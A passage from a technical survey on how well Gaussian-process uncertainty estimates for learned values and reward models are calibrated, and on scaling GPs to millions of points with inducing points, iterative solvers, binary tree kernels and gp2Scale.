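The correction works well for moderate mistakes. A bootstrap method that accounts only for uncertainty in the hyperparameters reached 85% and 69% in the last two rows. If the kernel is right, the corrected intervals are 70% longer than necessary. Rivera considers the extra length acceptable, since kernels are rarely exactly right.

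Under the roughest kernel, the true squared error at this point was about 4.3 times the model's variance. The correction can't fully make up for that, because no ratio may exceed 4. Raising the limit would allow larger corrections but also make them noisier.

### Rare and extreme actions

All these tests and repairs were designed for functions in general. For learned values, the most important errors may involve a few disastrous actions, and good average coverage can hide them.

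In an extreme example from Pion and Vazquez, every input $x$ between 0 and 1 has the same true value $c$, and the model predicts $c + \Phi^{-1}(x)$ with a standard deviation of 1. If test inputs are spread evenly, the PIT values are too, and exactly 95% of the 95% intervals contain $c$. But the intervals miss $c$ for every input below 0.025 or above 0.975. If those inputs were the dangerous actions, the model would pass both tests even though its intervals missed the true value of every dangerous action.

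Misses concentrate on extreme values even if the model is exactly right. Suppose values have mean 0 and variance 1, and each action gets one rating with noise variance 1. The posterior mean is then half the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The 95% intervals have the right coverage overall, but it depends on the true value:

| True value of the action | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
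| 0 | 99% |
| −2 | 78% |
| −3 | 41% |

The prior pulls the estimated values of terrible actions towards the average, and there are too few such actions to affect the overall coverage. One can test them separately, but even if the values of all 20 actions in a test fall inside their intervals, the true coverage could plausibly be as low as 86%.

### Actions that the agent chooses

Conformal guarantees require new cases to resemble old ones. An agent that picks the highest estimate breaks this requirement because the highest estimate tends to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose 30 options all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with correctly sized 95% intervals. The chance that an option's interval contains its true value is 95% if the option is picked at random, but only about $0.975^{30}$, or 47%, if it is picked for having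 the highest estimate.

A learner that chooses its own questions also collects unrepresentative data, and people's opinions may change between the test and the decision. Pion and Vazquez suggest recalibrating periodically, or giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Both methods need some feedback on the kinds of action the agent now considers, so neither helps with the first action of a new kind.

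### Whether the raters are right

Held-out ratings test whether the GP agrees with the raters. Suppose the raters all overrate flattering answers by 0.6, and the GP's standard deviation for the value of those answers is 0.3. If the GP has learned the raters' opinions correctly, its 95% intervals for new ratings, which include rating noise, will contain 95% of those ratings. But its 95% intervals for the value itself, which leave out that noise, will contain the true value only about 48% of the time.

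Neither conformal prediction nor the variance corrections can fix this, because both use the ratings as the ground truth. More ratings from the same people would narrow the intervals and worsen their coverage of the true value. Detecting the error requires a better source of judgment, such as experts with more time or people who have seen the consequences of the action.

### Can wrong variances still rank actions by risk?

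Miscalibrated uncertainty can still be useful. An agent that can ask about only a tenth of its decisions just needs to rank them by uncertainty, and multiplying every standard deviation by 2.7 would not change the ranking. Xu and colleagues' reward model benefited more from sending its most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge than from sending random ones.

But a wrong kernel can also reverse the order. Suppose one feature describes who is harmed and another how the action is worded. In truth, values change quickly with the first (length-scale 1) and slowly with the second (length-scale 3), but the model has them the wrong way round. It knows the exact value of one action and considers two others, each of which differs from it by one unit in a single feature:

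| What differs | Model's standard deviation | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Wording | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The agent would ask about the new wording and go ahead with the new victim. Multiplying both standard deviations by the same factor would not help.

Nabail and colleagues also found some reason for doubt when they tested whether subtracting the uncertainty terms, instead of adding them, could make their trained robot cautious. Success rates fell on all four tasks they report, from 77.7% to 30.8% for opening a drawer and from 86.2% to 51.0% for pressing a coffee machine's button. They suggest that their uncertainty is a useful signal for exploration but not a reliable proxy for risk. But the experiment measured completed tasks, not accidents, so excessive caution could also explain the drop.

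A direct test would sort held-out actions by standard deviation, divide them into groups, and compare the average error size in each group. It needs many actions, because the size of any single error is mostly luck. If one action has twice the standard deviation of another, and both figures are correct, the first has the larger error only 70% of the time. The standard deviation should also predict error size better than a simple alternative, such as distance from the nearest rated action.

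For a safety application, the test should include actions found by the agent's own search, weight errors by the harm they would do, and use more careful judges than the original raters. If the most uncertain tenth of actions contains no more of the serious errors than a random tenth, the agent is asking about the wrong actions.

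## How much data a Gaussian process can handle

Exact Gaussian process (GP) regression compares every pair of data points, so its memory use and computing time grow much faster than the data. Since 2019, researchers have run GPs on one million to ten million points by changing either the calculation or the kernel, far above the widely believed limit of about 10,000 points described in *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2026). Most of these changes also affect the uncertainty estimates. Reward models for language models learn from far more than 10,000 comparisons.

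### The cost of an exact calculation

The formulas for the posterior mean and variance use the matrix $K + \sigma^2 I$, which has $n^2$ entries for $n$ ratings. Programs usually store each entry in 8 bytes. They normally solve equations with this matrix by Cholesky factorisation, which writes it as a triangular matrix times its transpose. The triangular matrix has about $n^2/2$ entries, and computing each one takes a sum of up to $n$ products, so the factorisation takes about $n^3/3$ operations.

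| Points | Memory for the matrix | One factorisation at 10 trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 0.03 seconds |
| 62,000 | 31 GB | 8 seconds |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 33 seconds |
| 124,000 | 123 GB | 64 seconds |
| 1 million | 8 TB | 9 hours |
| 10 million | 800 TB | 1 year |

These times are too low, because the hardware won't always run at full speed. Fitting the hyperparameters also needs a new factorisation for every setting tried, so trying a hundred settings on a million points would take more than five weeks. Noack and colleagues consider memory a more serious problem than time, because waiting longer doesn't help if the matrix doesn't fit in memory.

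The rows for 62,000 and 124,000 points correspond to UltraFeedback, the smallest training set in *RewardUQ*, with about 62,000 comparisons. Each comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so one option is to put the GP on those differences. The covariance between the differences $f(a) - f(b)$ and $f(c) - f(d)$ is

$$k(a, c) - k(a, d) - k(b, c) + k(b, d),$$

and the matrix over the pairs takes 31 GB. The other option is a matrix over the separate answers. There may be up to 124,000 of them, which takes 123 GB. Either is possible on current data-centre hardware, but the Laplace approximation needs a new factorisation for every Newton step. For the 26 million comparisons behind the Skywork reward models, the smaller matrix would take 5,400 TB.

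The uncertainty also takes more computation than the prediction. Once the program has solved for the weights on the ratings, computing the mean for a new action takes about $n$ multiplications. Computing the variance takes about $n^2$, and the program has to repeat that calculation for every new action.

### Inducing points

One way to save work is to summarise the data with $m$ inducing points, a small set of stand-in inputs $Z$. Engel and colleagues' dictionary of representative states is a similar idea. Cohen, Daulton and Osborne (2022), in *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels*, write the basic version as a kernel of its own:

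$$k^Z(x, x') = k(x, Z)\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,k(Z, x').$$

Two actions are now related only through the inducing points. The calculation takes about $nm^2$ operations, and its largest matrix has $nm$ entries. With $n = 62{,}000$ comparisons and $m = 1{,}000$ inducing points, $nm^2$ is about 3,800 times smaller than $n^3$, and the matrix uses 0.5 GB of memory.

The basic version gives the lowest variance to actions far from the data, where the variance should be highest. If an action is far from every inducing point, $k(x, Z)$ is close to zero, so its prior variance $k^Z(x, x)$ is close to zero too.

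Michalis Titsias proposed a better version in 2009. It chooses the inducing points so that the approximate posterior is as close as possible to the exact one, and it adds back the prior variance that the inducing points don't explain, $k(x, x) - k^Z(x, x)$. In 2013, James Hensman and colleagues adapted it to process data in small random batches. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (Stephenson, 2026) calls the result perhaps the most widely accepted approximation.

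The example with two ratings, $+1$ at $x = 0$ and $-1$ at $x = 1$, shows what each version does:

| Action | Exact GP | Basic version, inducing points at 0 and 1 | Titsias's version, one inducing point at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ (rated $+1$) | 0.80 ± 0.29 | 0.80 ± 0.29 | 0.27 ± 0.26 |
| $x = 1$ (rated $-1$) | −0.80 ± 0.29 | −0.80 ± 0.29 | 0.16 ± 0.81 |
| $x = 3$ | −0.25 ± 0.99 | −0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |
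| $x = 5$ | 0 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 0.0002 | 0 ± 1.00 |

With inducing points at both rated actions, the basic version gets every mean right, but it gives almost no uncertainty for its predicted value of zero at the unfamiliar action, $x = 5$. Titsias's version would match the exact GP in every row with the same two inducing points.

With only one inducing point, the approximation gives the disliked action a positive value, although the standard deviation of 0.81 at least shows that this estimate is uncertain. At $x = 0$, the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.27, but the standard deviation gets slightly smaller, so it gives no sign of the error. The estimate falls because the approximation has to fit both ratings through a single inducing point, and so treats them as conflicting measurements of nearly the same thing. Adding back the missing variance therefore helps far from the inducing points but not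 at them.

A Gaussian process with too few inducing points smooths over local detail, including a single terrible action among good ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes* that for very irregular functions, the number of inducing points has to approach the number of data points, which cancels the computational savings.

### Iterative solvers

Iterative solvers keep the original kernel and avoid the factorisation. Write $H$ for $K + \sigma^2 I$. To find the $v$ for which $Hv = b$, the solver starts from a guess and improves it in steps that reduce

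$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v - b^\top v,$$

which is smallest at the exact solution. In the best-known method, conjugate gradients, each step multiplies $H$ by one vector and so takes about $n^2$ operations. If $s$ steps are enough, the total is $sn^2$. The program can also recompute the entries of $H$ whenever it needs them, without ever storing the matrix.

The number of steps needed grows at most roughly as the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $H$ to the smallest. With 62,000 points, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, this ratio can't exceed about 620,000. Its square root is about 790, far below the number of points.

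Preconditioning reduces the number of steps further by first transforming the problem with a rough inverse that takes little compute. In *nuGPR*, Zhao and Sarin (2025) group the data into clusters and build the rough inverse from the blocks of the matrix that describe each cluster. Conjugate gradients then usually needed only 2 to 10 steps. They also approximate the covariances between clusters, using one representative point per cluster. Their program ran up to twice as fast as GPyTorch, a standard GP library, and used up to 12 times less memory.

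Stopping conjugate gradients early can only make the intervals too wide, provided the method starts from zero. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus $k_*^\top H^{-1} k_*$, the reduction due to the data, and conjugate gradients started from zero never overestimate that reduction. In the two-rating example, one step gives a standard deviation of 0.41 at $x = 0$, and the second step gives the exact value, 0.29. The estimated mean happens to be exact after one step, so checking only the predictions would not reveal the error in the variance.

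Noack and colleagues credit a 2019 method with taking exact GPs past a million points by running conjugate gradients on graphics processors. *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference* (Dong, Lin and Hernández-Lobato, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which an agent keeps adding data and must solve a slightly larger system of equations each time. Solvers usually start again from zero, but Dong and colleagues start from the previous solution. They tried three starting values for the new points: zero, a multiple of the remaining error, and the best possible values with the old ones held fixed.

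The experiment added 100 points to 1,000 on five datasets. The simplest initial guess made conjugate gradients 1.4 times faster on average and a method called alternating projections 4 times faster. The largest speed-up was 19 times. These problems are small enough to solve exactly in a fraction of a second, so the results aren't evidence of a similar speed-up with millions of points.

Another experiment used Thompson sampling with a fixed number of solver steps per update, starting with 5,000 points and adding 100 at a time. Warm starts improved the best value found by up to 13% with conjugate gradients and 46% with stochastic gradient descent, because the solver's progress accumulated from one update to the next.

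### The binary tree kernel

Another approach is to choose a kernel whose matrix has a special structure. The calculation can then be exact, but as Cao and colleagues explain, this means that it solves the new model exactly, not that it reproduces the results of a GP with a common kernel.

Cohen, who proposed the pessimistic agent with Hutter, developed the binary tree kernel with Daulton and Osborne. It works as follows:

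1. Rescale every coordinate of the inputs to run from 0 to 1.
2. Write each coordinate in binary, to a precision of $p$ bits. With $d$ coordinates, each input becomes a string of $q = dp$ bits.
3. Put the bits in a fixed order, the same for every input.
4. Let the covariance of two inputs depend on how many bits they share before the first difference:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{q} w_i\,\big[\text{the first } i \text{ bits of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree}\big],$$

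where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and no weight $w_i$ is negative. The inputs are like leaves on a tree that branches at every bit, and the covariance depends on how far up the tree two leaves separate. Cohen and colleagues fit the weights and the order of the bits by marginal likelihood.

Take a single coordinate with three bits and weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Someone rates the action at 0.49 as $+1$, with a noise variance of 0.1:

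| Action | Bits | Covariance with 0.49 | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (rated $+1$) | 011 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 011 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 010 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 001 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 0.51 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The actions at 0.40 and 0.49 have the same bits, so the model treats their values as identical. The action at 0.51 is much closer to the rated one, but it lies across the first split, so the rating provides no information about it. Changing the order of the bits wouldn't help, because 0.49 and 0.51 differ in each of their first eight bits.

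Predictions are therefore flat within each cell and jump at the edges. Cohen and colleagues point out that searching for the best action by following the slope of the predicted value won't work. The model also can't represent a disaster that occupies only part of a cell.

The speed comes from the structure of the kernel matrix. At each level of the tree, the data fall into separate groups, and the kernel adds the same number, $w_i$, to every pair within a group. Each group therefore adds a simple matrix of the form $c\,uu^\top$, and a standard formula updates the inverse:

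$$(A + c\,uu^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}uu^\top A^{-1}}{1/c + u^\top A^{-1} u}.$$

Groups at the same level don't overlap, so updating a whole level takes time proportional to $n$. Sorting the bit strings takes time proportional to $n \log n$, so it takes most of the time for large enough datasets. On a dataset of household electricity use with 1.3 million points and 88 bits per point, sorting and calculating the likelihood each took about 1 second on one graphics processor. An array with 88 numbers per point takes 0.9 GB, whereas the full kernel matrix would take almost 14 TB.

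### Benchmarks for the binary tree kernel

Cohen and colleagues tested an average of 20 trees on 12 standard datasets. They measured the typical prediction error and the negative log likelihood, a score that penalises both wrong predictions and standard deviations of the wrong size. Lower is better for both. For comparison, the number in brackets, $1.42 + \ln e$, is the negative log likelihood that the same predictions would get if every standard deviation were equal to their typical error $e$.

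| Dataset | Points | Coordinates | Binary tree error | Binary tree score | Matérn error | Matérn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Electric | 1,311,539 | 11 | 0.029 | −2.57 (−2.12) | 0.055 | −0.15 (−1.48) |
| Buzz | 373,280 | 77 | 0.801 | 1.20 (1.20) | 0.288 | 0.27 (0.17) |
| 3DRoad | 278,319 | 3 | 0.187 | −0.25 (−0.26) | 0.101 | 0.91 (−0.87) |
| CTslice | 34,240 | 385 | 0.116 | −2.53 (−0.74) | 0.262 | −0.89 (0.08) |
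| Kin40k | 25,600 | 8 | 0.580 | 0.87 (0.87) | 0.099 | −0.26 (−0.89) |

The binary tree GP had the best likelihood on six of the twelve datasets and the lowest error on five, counting ties. It was also the fastest method on three of the four largest datasets. It took about two hours on House Electric using one graphics processor, compared with an estimated ten for the Matérn GP. But its error on Kin40k was almost six times the Matérn GP's.

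The bracketed numbers are a better guide to the uncertainty. The binary tree's standard deviations scored much better than a constant would have on House Electric and CTslice, so they were informative there, but they were no better than a constant on Buzz, 3DRoad and Kin40k.

The Matérn results come from the 2019 paper that ran exact GPs on more than a million points. The GPs' predictions were often the most accurate, but on ten of the twelve datasets their standard deviations scored worse than a constant standard deviation would have. Running an exact kernel on a million points did not produce uncertainty estimates of the right size. The cause could be the kernel, the fitted noise or the iterative solver.

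Some of the binary tree's failures came from a fixable problem in how it converted inputs to bits. Its default settings gave each Buzz coordinate only two bits, so many different inputs got identical strings. Only 0.5% of the strings were unique, although 98.5% of the original inputs were. After Cohen and colleagues spread the values of each coordinate more evenly and added a third bit, the score on Buzz improved from 1.20 to 0.02, better than any other method's.

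### gp2Scale: ten million points

Noack and colleagues argue that kernel matrices are full of nonzero numbers only because common kernels never return exactly zero. Their method, gp2Scale, builds on Wendland kernels, which do. With $t = |x - x'|/r_0$, the main one is

$$k(x, x') = (1 - t)^8\,(32t^3 + 25t^2 + 8t + 1) \quad\text{if } t < 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The correlation is 0.51 at a quarter of the radius $r_0$, 0.06 at half of it, and zero from the radius outwards. With this kernel, any action farther than $r_0$ from every rated action has exactly the prior mean and variance, so the ratings do not reduce uncertainty about unfamiliar actions.

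A fixed radius would rule out any correlation between distant points. One version of the kernel therefore lets the length-scale vary from place to place. Another adds terms $g(x)\,g(x')$, where $g$ is a sum of bumps that are zero outside small regions. Function values in two distant regions with bumps can then be correlated, while most other distant pairs of points still have zero covariance.

Nobody knows in advance which entries are zero, so the program still has to calculate all $n^2$ entries. It divides the data into blocks and sends each pair of blocks to one of many graphics processors, which returns only the nonzero entries. A central computer assembles these into one sparse matrix and solves the equations. The program repeats this for each new setting of the hyperparameters.

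The savings depend on how many covariances are zero. In a timing test with 200,000 points, solving the equations took about 0.01 seconds when each point had a nonzero covariance with itself and, on average, less than one other point, which means the model barely generalised from one point to another. It took 7 seconds when each point had a nonzero covariance with about 128 others.

The largest run used 10 million temperature measurements from across the United States, with three coordinates each. Testing each setting of the hyperparameters took 477 seconds on 1,024 A100 GPUs. The researchers tried about 500 settings on a subset of a million points, then had time for only 100 on the full dataset. They expect a complete run to need about 1,000 settings, which would take five and a half days and about 136,000 GPU-hours.

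They compared the results with approximations. The Vecchia approximation puts the points in order and conditions each one on only a few earlier neighbours. Leaving out data can only raise a GP's variance if the hyperparameters stay fixed, so a prediction from a few neighbours is never more confident than one from all the data. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in the table measures accuracy and uncertainty together. Lower is better in every row:

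| Test | Points | Coordinates | Inducing points | Vecchia | gp2Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US topography, error | 20,000 | 2 | 266.5 | 150.0 | 136.3 |
| US topography, CRPS | 20,000 | 2 | 148.0 | 78.4 | 63.8 |
| Is this handwritten digit a 5? (Brier score) | 60,000 | 784 | 0.033 | not run | 0.018 |
| US temperatures, error | 10 million | 3 | 5.90 | 2.860 | 2.851 |

In the topography test, gp2Scale did better on both accuracy and uncertainty, but the inducing-point method had only 100 inducing points. In another test, the inducing-point method had only ten points for a function with a $\cos(400x)$ term, which completes about 64 cycles per unit of $x$. Ten points were too few to follow that oscillation, and the method's intervals were far too wide.

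On the temperature data, gp2Scale's error was only 0.3% lower than that of the Vecchia approximation, which ran in 5.2 hours on a single processor core. Noack and colleagues reported only the error, from one run, so their result doesn't show whether the largest exact GP so far estimated its uncertainty correctly. They recommend approximations when time and hardware are limited, and gp2Scale for dense data from functions whose behaviour varies from place to place.

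### Multi-resolution and neural-feature GPs

Cao and colleagues build the value function from bumps of many widths, with one bump centred on each data point. Wide bumps capture the overall trend, and narrow ones add detail. Most pairs of bumps don't overlap, so the matrix of their overlaps is mostly zeros, and training time grows as $n \log^2 n$ for $n$ data points. With 6 million points in two dimensions, training took 174 seconds and used 107.5 GB of memory on 16 ordinary processors.

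Without a correction, this model would be severely over-confident. If there are $n$ bumps and $n$ noise-free observations, the observations determine every weight, so the variance is zero everywhere, even where there is no data. (A compactly supported kernel, such as Wendland's, doesn't have this problem.) Cao and colleagues correct the variance by adding the square of one more function, $\phi^*(x)$, which is zero at every data point and grows with distance from the data.

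The epistemic uncertainty is then a chosen function of distance. In one test, they removed a strip of data and had the model predict values inside it. It missed the dips there, but its variance rose, as it should. They acknowledge that the variance may be inaccurate because it depends only on where the data are, and that they don't fit hyperparameters. The default settings also failed badly on one synthetic function, giving a normalised CRPS of 0.345. Adjusting the width of the bumps reduced it to 0.035. In a comparison on 100,000 points, the Vecchia approximation was slower but usually more accurate.

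Stephenson trains a neural network to turn each input into $p$ features and uses their dot product as the kernel. The calculation then inverts a $p \times p$ matrix, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to $n$. A Bayesian linear head on a language model reduces computation in the same way. With 4,096 features, the matrix takes 0.13 GB of memory, regardless of the number of comparisons.

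On standard datasets, this method trained faster than a GP with inducing points and was usually more accurate. For regression, though, Stephenson reports only squared errors, reasoning that a separate recalibration step largely determines the final calibration. Recalibration can correct the overall size of the intervals, but it doesn't show that the model is more uncertain where its predictions are likely to be less accurate.

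### Does the 10,000-point rule still hold?

For dense, exact computation on an ordinary computer, the rule is still a fair guide, if slightly cautious. A matrix for 10,000 points fits in a laptop's memory, while one for 100,000 needs a large data-centre processor. The runs that went far beyond the rule all needed something extra:

| Method | Points | Coordinates | Hardware | Time | Test of the uncertainty |
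|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative solver, Matérn kernel | 1.3 million | 11 | 8 graphics processors | about 1.2 hours | Likelihood worse than with a constant standard deviation |
| Binary tree kernel | 1.3 million | 11 | 1 graphics processor | 2 hours | Likelihood better than with a constant standard deviation |
| Multi-resolution | 6 million | 2 | 16 ordinary processors | 3 minutes | Normalised CRPS of 0.04 |
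| gp2Scale | 10 million | 3 | 1,024 graphics processors | 13 hours, unfinished | None |

Every dataset in the table has at most 11 coordinates, and the two largest have two or three. None of these tests measured how often the intervals contained the true value.

### Why text remains hard

A language model turns a text into a vector with thousands of coordinates, and distances between points become nearly equal in so many dimensions. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians, the squared distance between two random points would have a relative spread of $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 82% for three coordinates but 2% for 4,096. Suppose the length-scale of a squared-exponential kernel gives a typical pair a correlation of 0.1. In three dimensions, 95% of pairs would have correlations between 0.001 and 0.85. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% would fall between 0.09 and 0.11, so the kernel would give similar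 and dissimilar texts nearly the same correlation.

A kernel with a cut-off radius does no better. If the radius is slightly below the typical distance between inputs, almost every covariance is zero and the model doesn't generalise, but if it is slightly above, almost none is zero and the matrix is no longer sparse.

If each bit splits the data evenly, nearly all of the 62,000 comparisons are alone on their branches of the binary tree after 16 bits, so at most 16 of the 4,096 coordinates affect most of the covariances. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the time for a prediction grew as $\log^d n$, where $n$ is the number of points and $d$ is the number of coordinates. With a million points and base-2 logarithms, $\log^d n$ is about 160,000 for four coordinates and about $10^{13}$ for ten.

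Distances between real vectors vary more than distances between vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates, because the coordinates of real vectors are related. gp2Scale classified images of handwritten digits well, even though each image has 784 pixels. Noack and colleagues still advise plotting the distances between inputs first, because these distances fall in a narrow range.

It also helps if the value function depends on only a few combinations of coordinates. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes GPs that learned value functions for economic models with up to 500 continuous state variables, after a method called active subspaces had found the few directions along which the value function varied most. For text, a neural network has to find those directions, so the GP's uncertainty estimates are only as reliable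 as the network's features.

### When feedback is scarce

A person who answered one comparison every 10 seconds would need 28 hours to answer 10,000 and more than four 40-hour weeks to answer 62,000. The studies in which people taught a robot or a program directly used far fewer comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues asked each person 50 questions, and the ten daily sessions on kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues discuss came to only 600 comparisons. A matrix for the 1,200 options in 600 comparisons takes 12 MB, and factorising it takes a fraction of a second. An assistant that learns from one owner can therefore use an exact GP with an ordinary kernel.

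The dataset can become too large for an exact GP when many people or AI judges supply comparisons, or when an agent learns from a stream of rewards. At ten rewards a second, an agent receives more than 10,000 in 17 minutes. A simple remedy is to fit an exact GP to only part of the data. For fixed hyperparameters, the posterior variance doesn't depend on the ratings, so a program can choose the 10,000 most informative actions before looking at their scores. Discarding the rest can widen the intervals but never narrow them, and it loses little if the discarded points are near-repeats, like the extra ratings of honest, kind actions in the earlier example.
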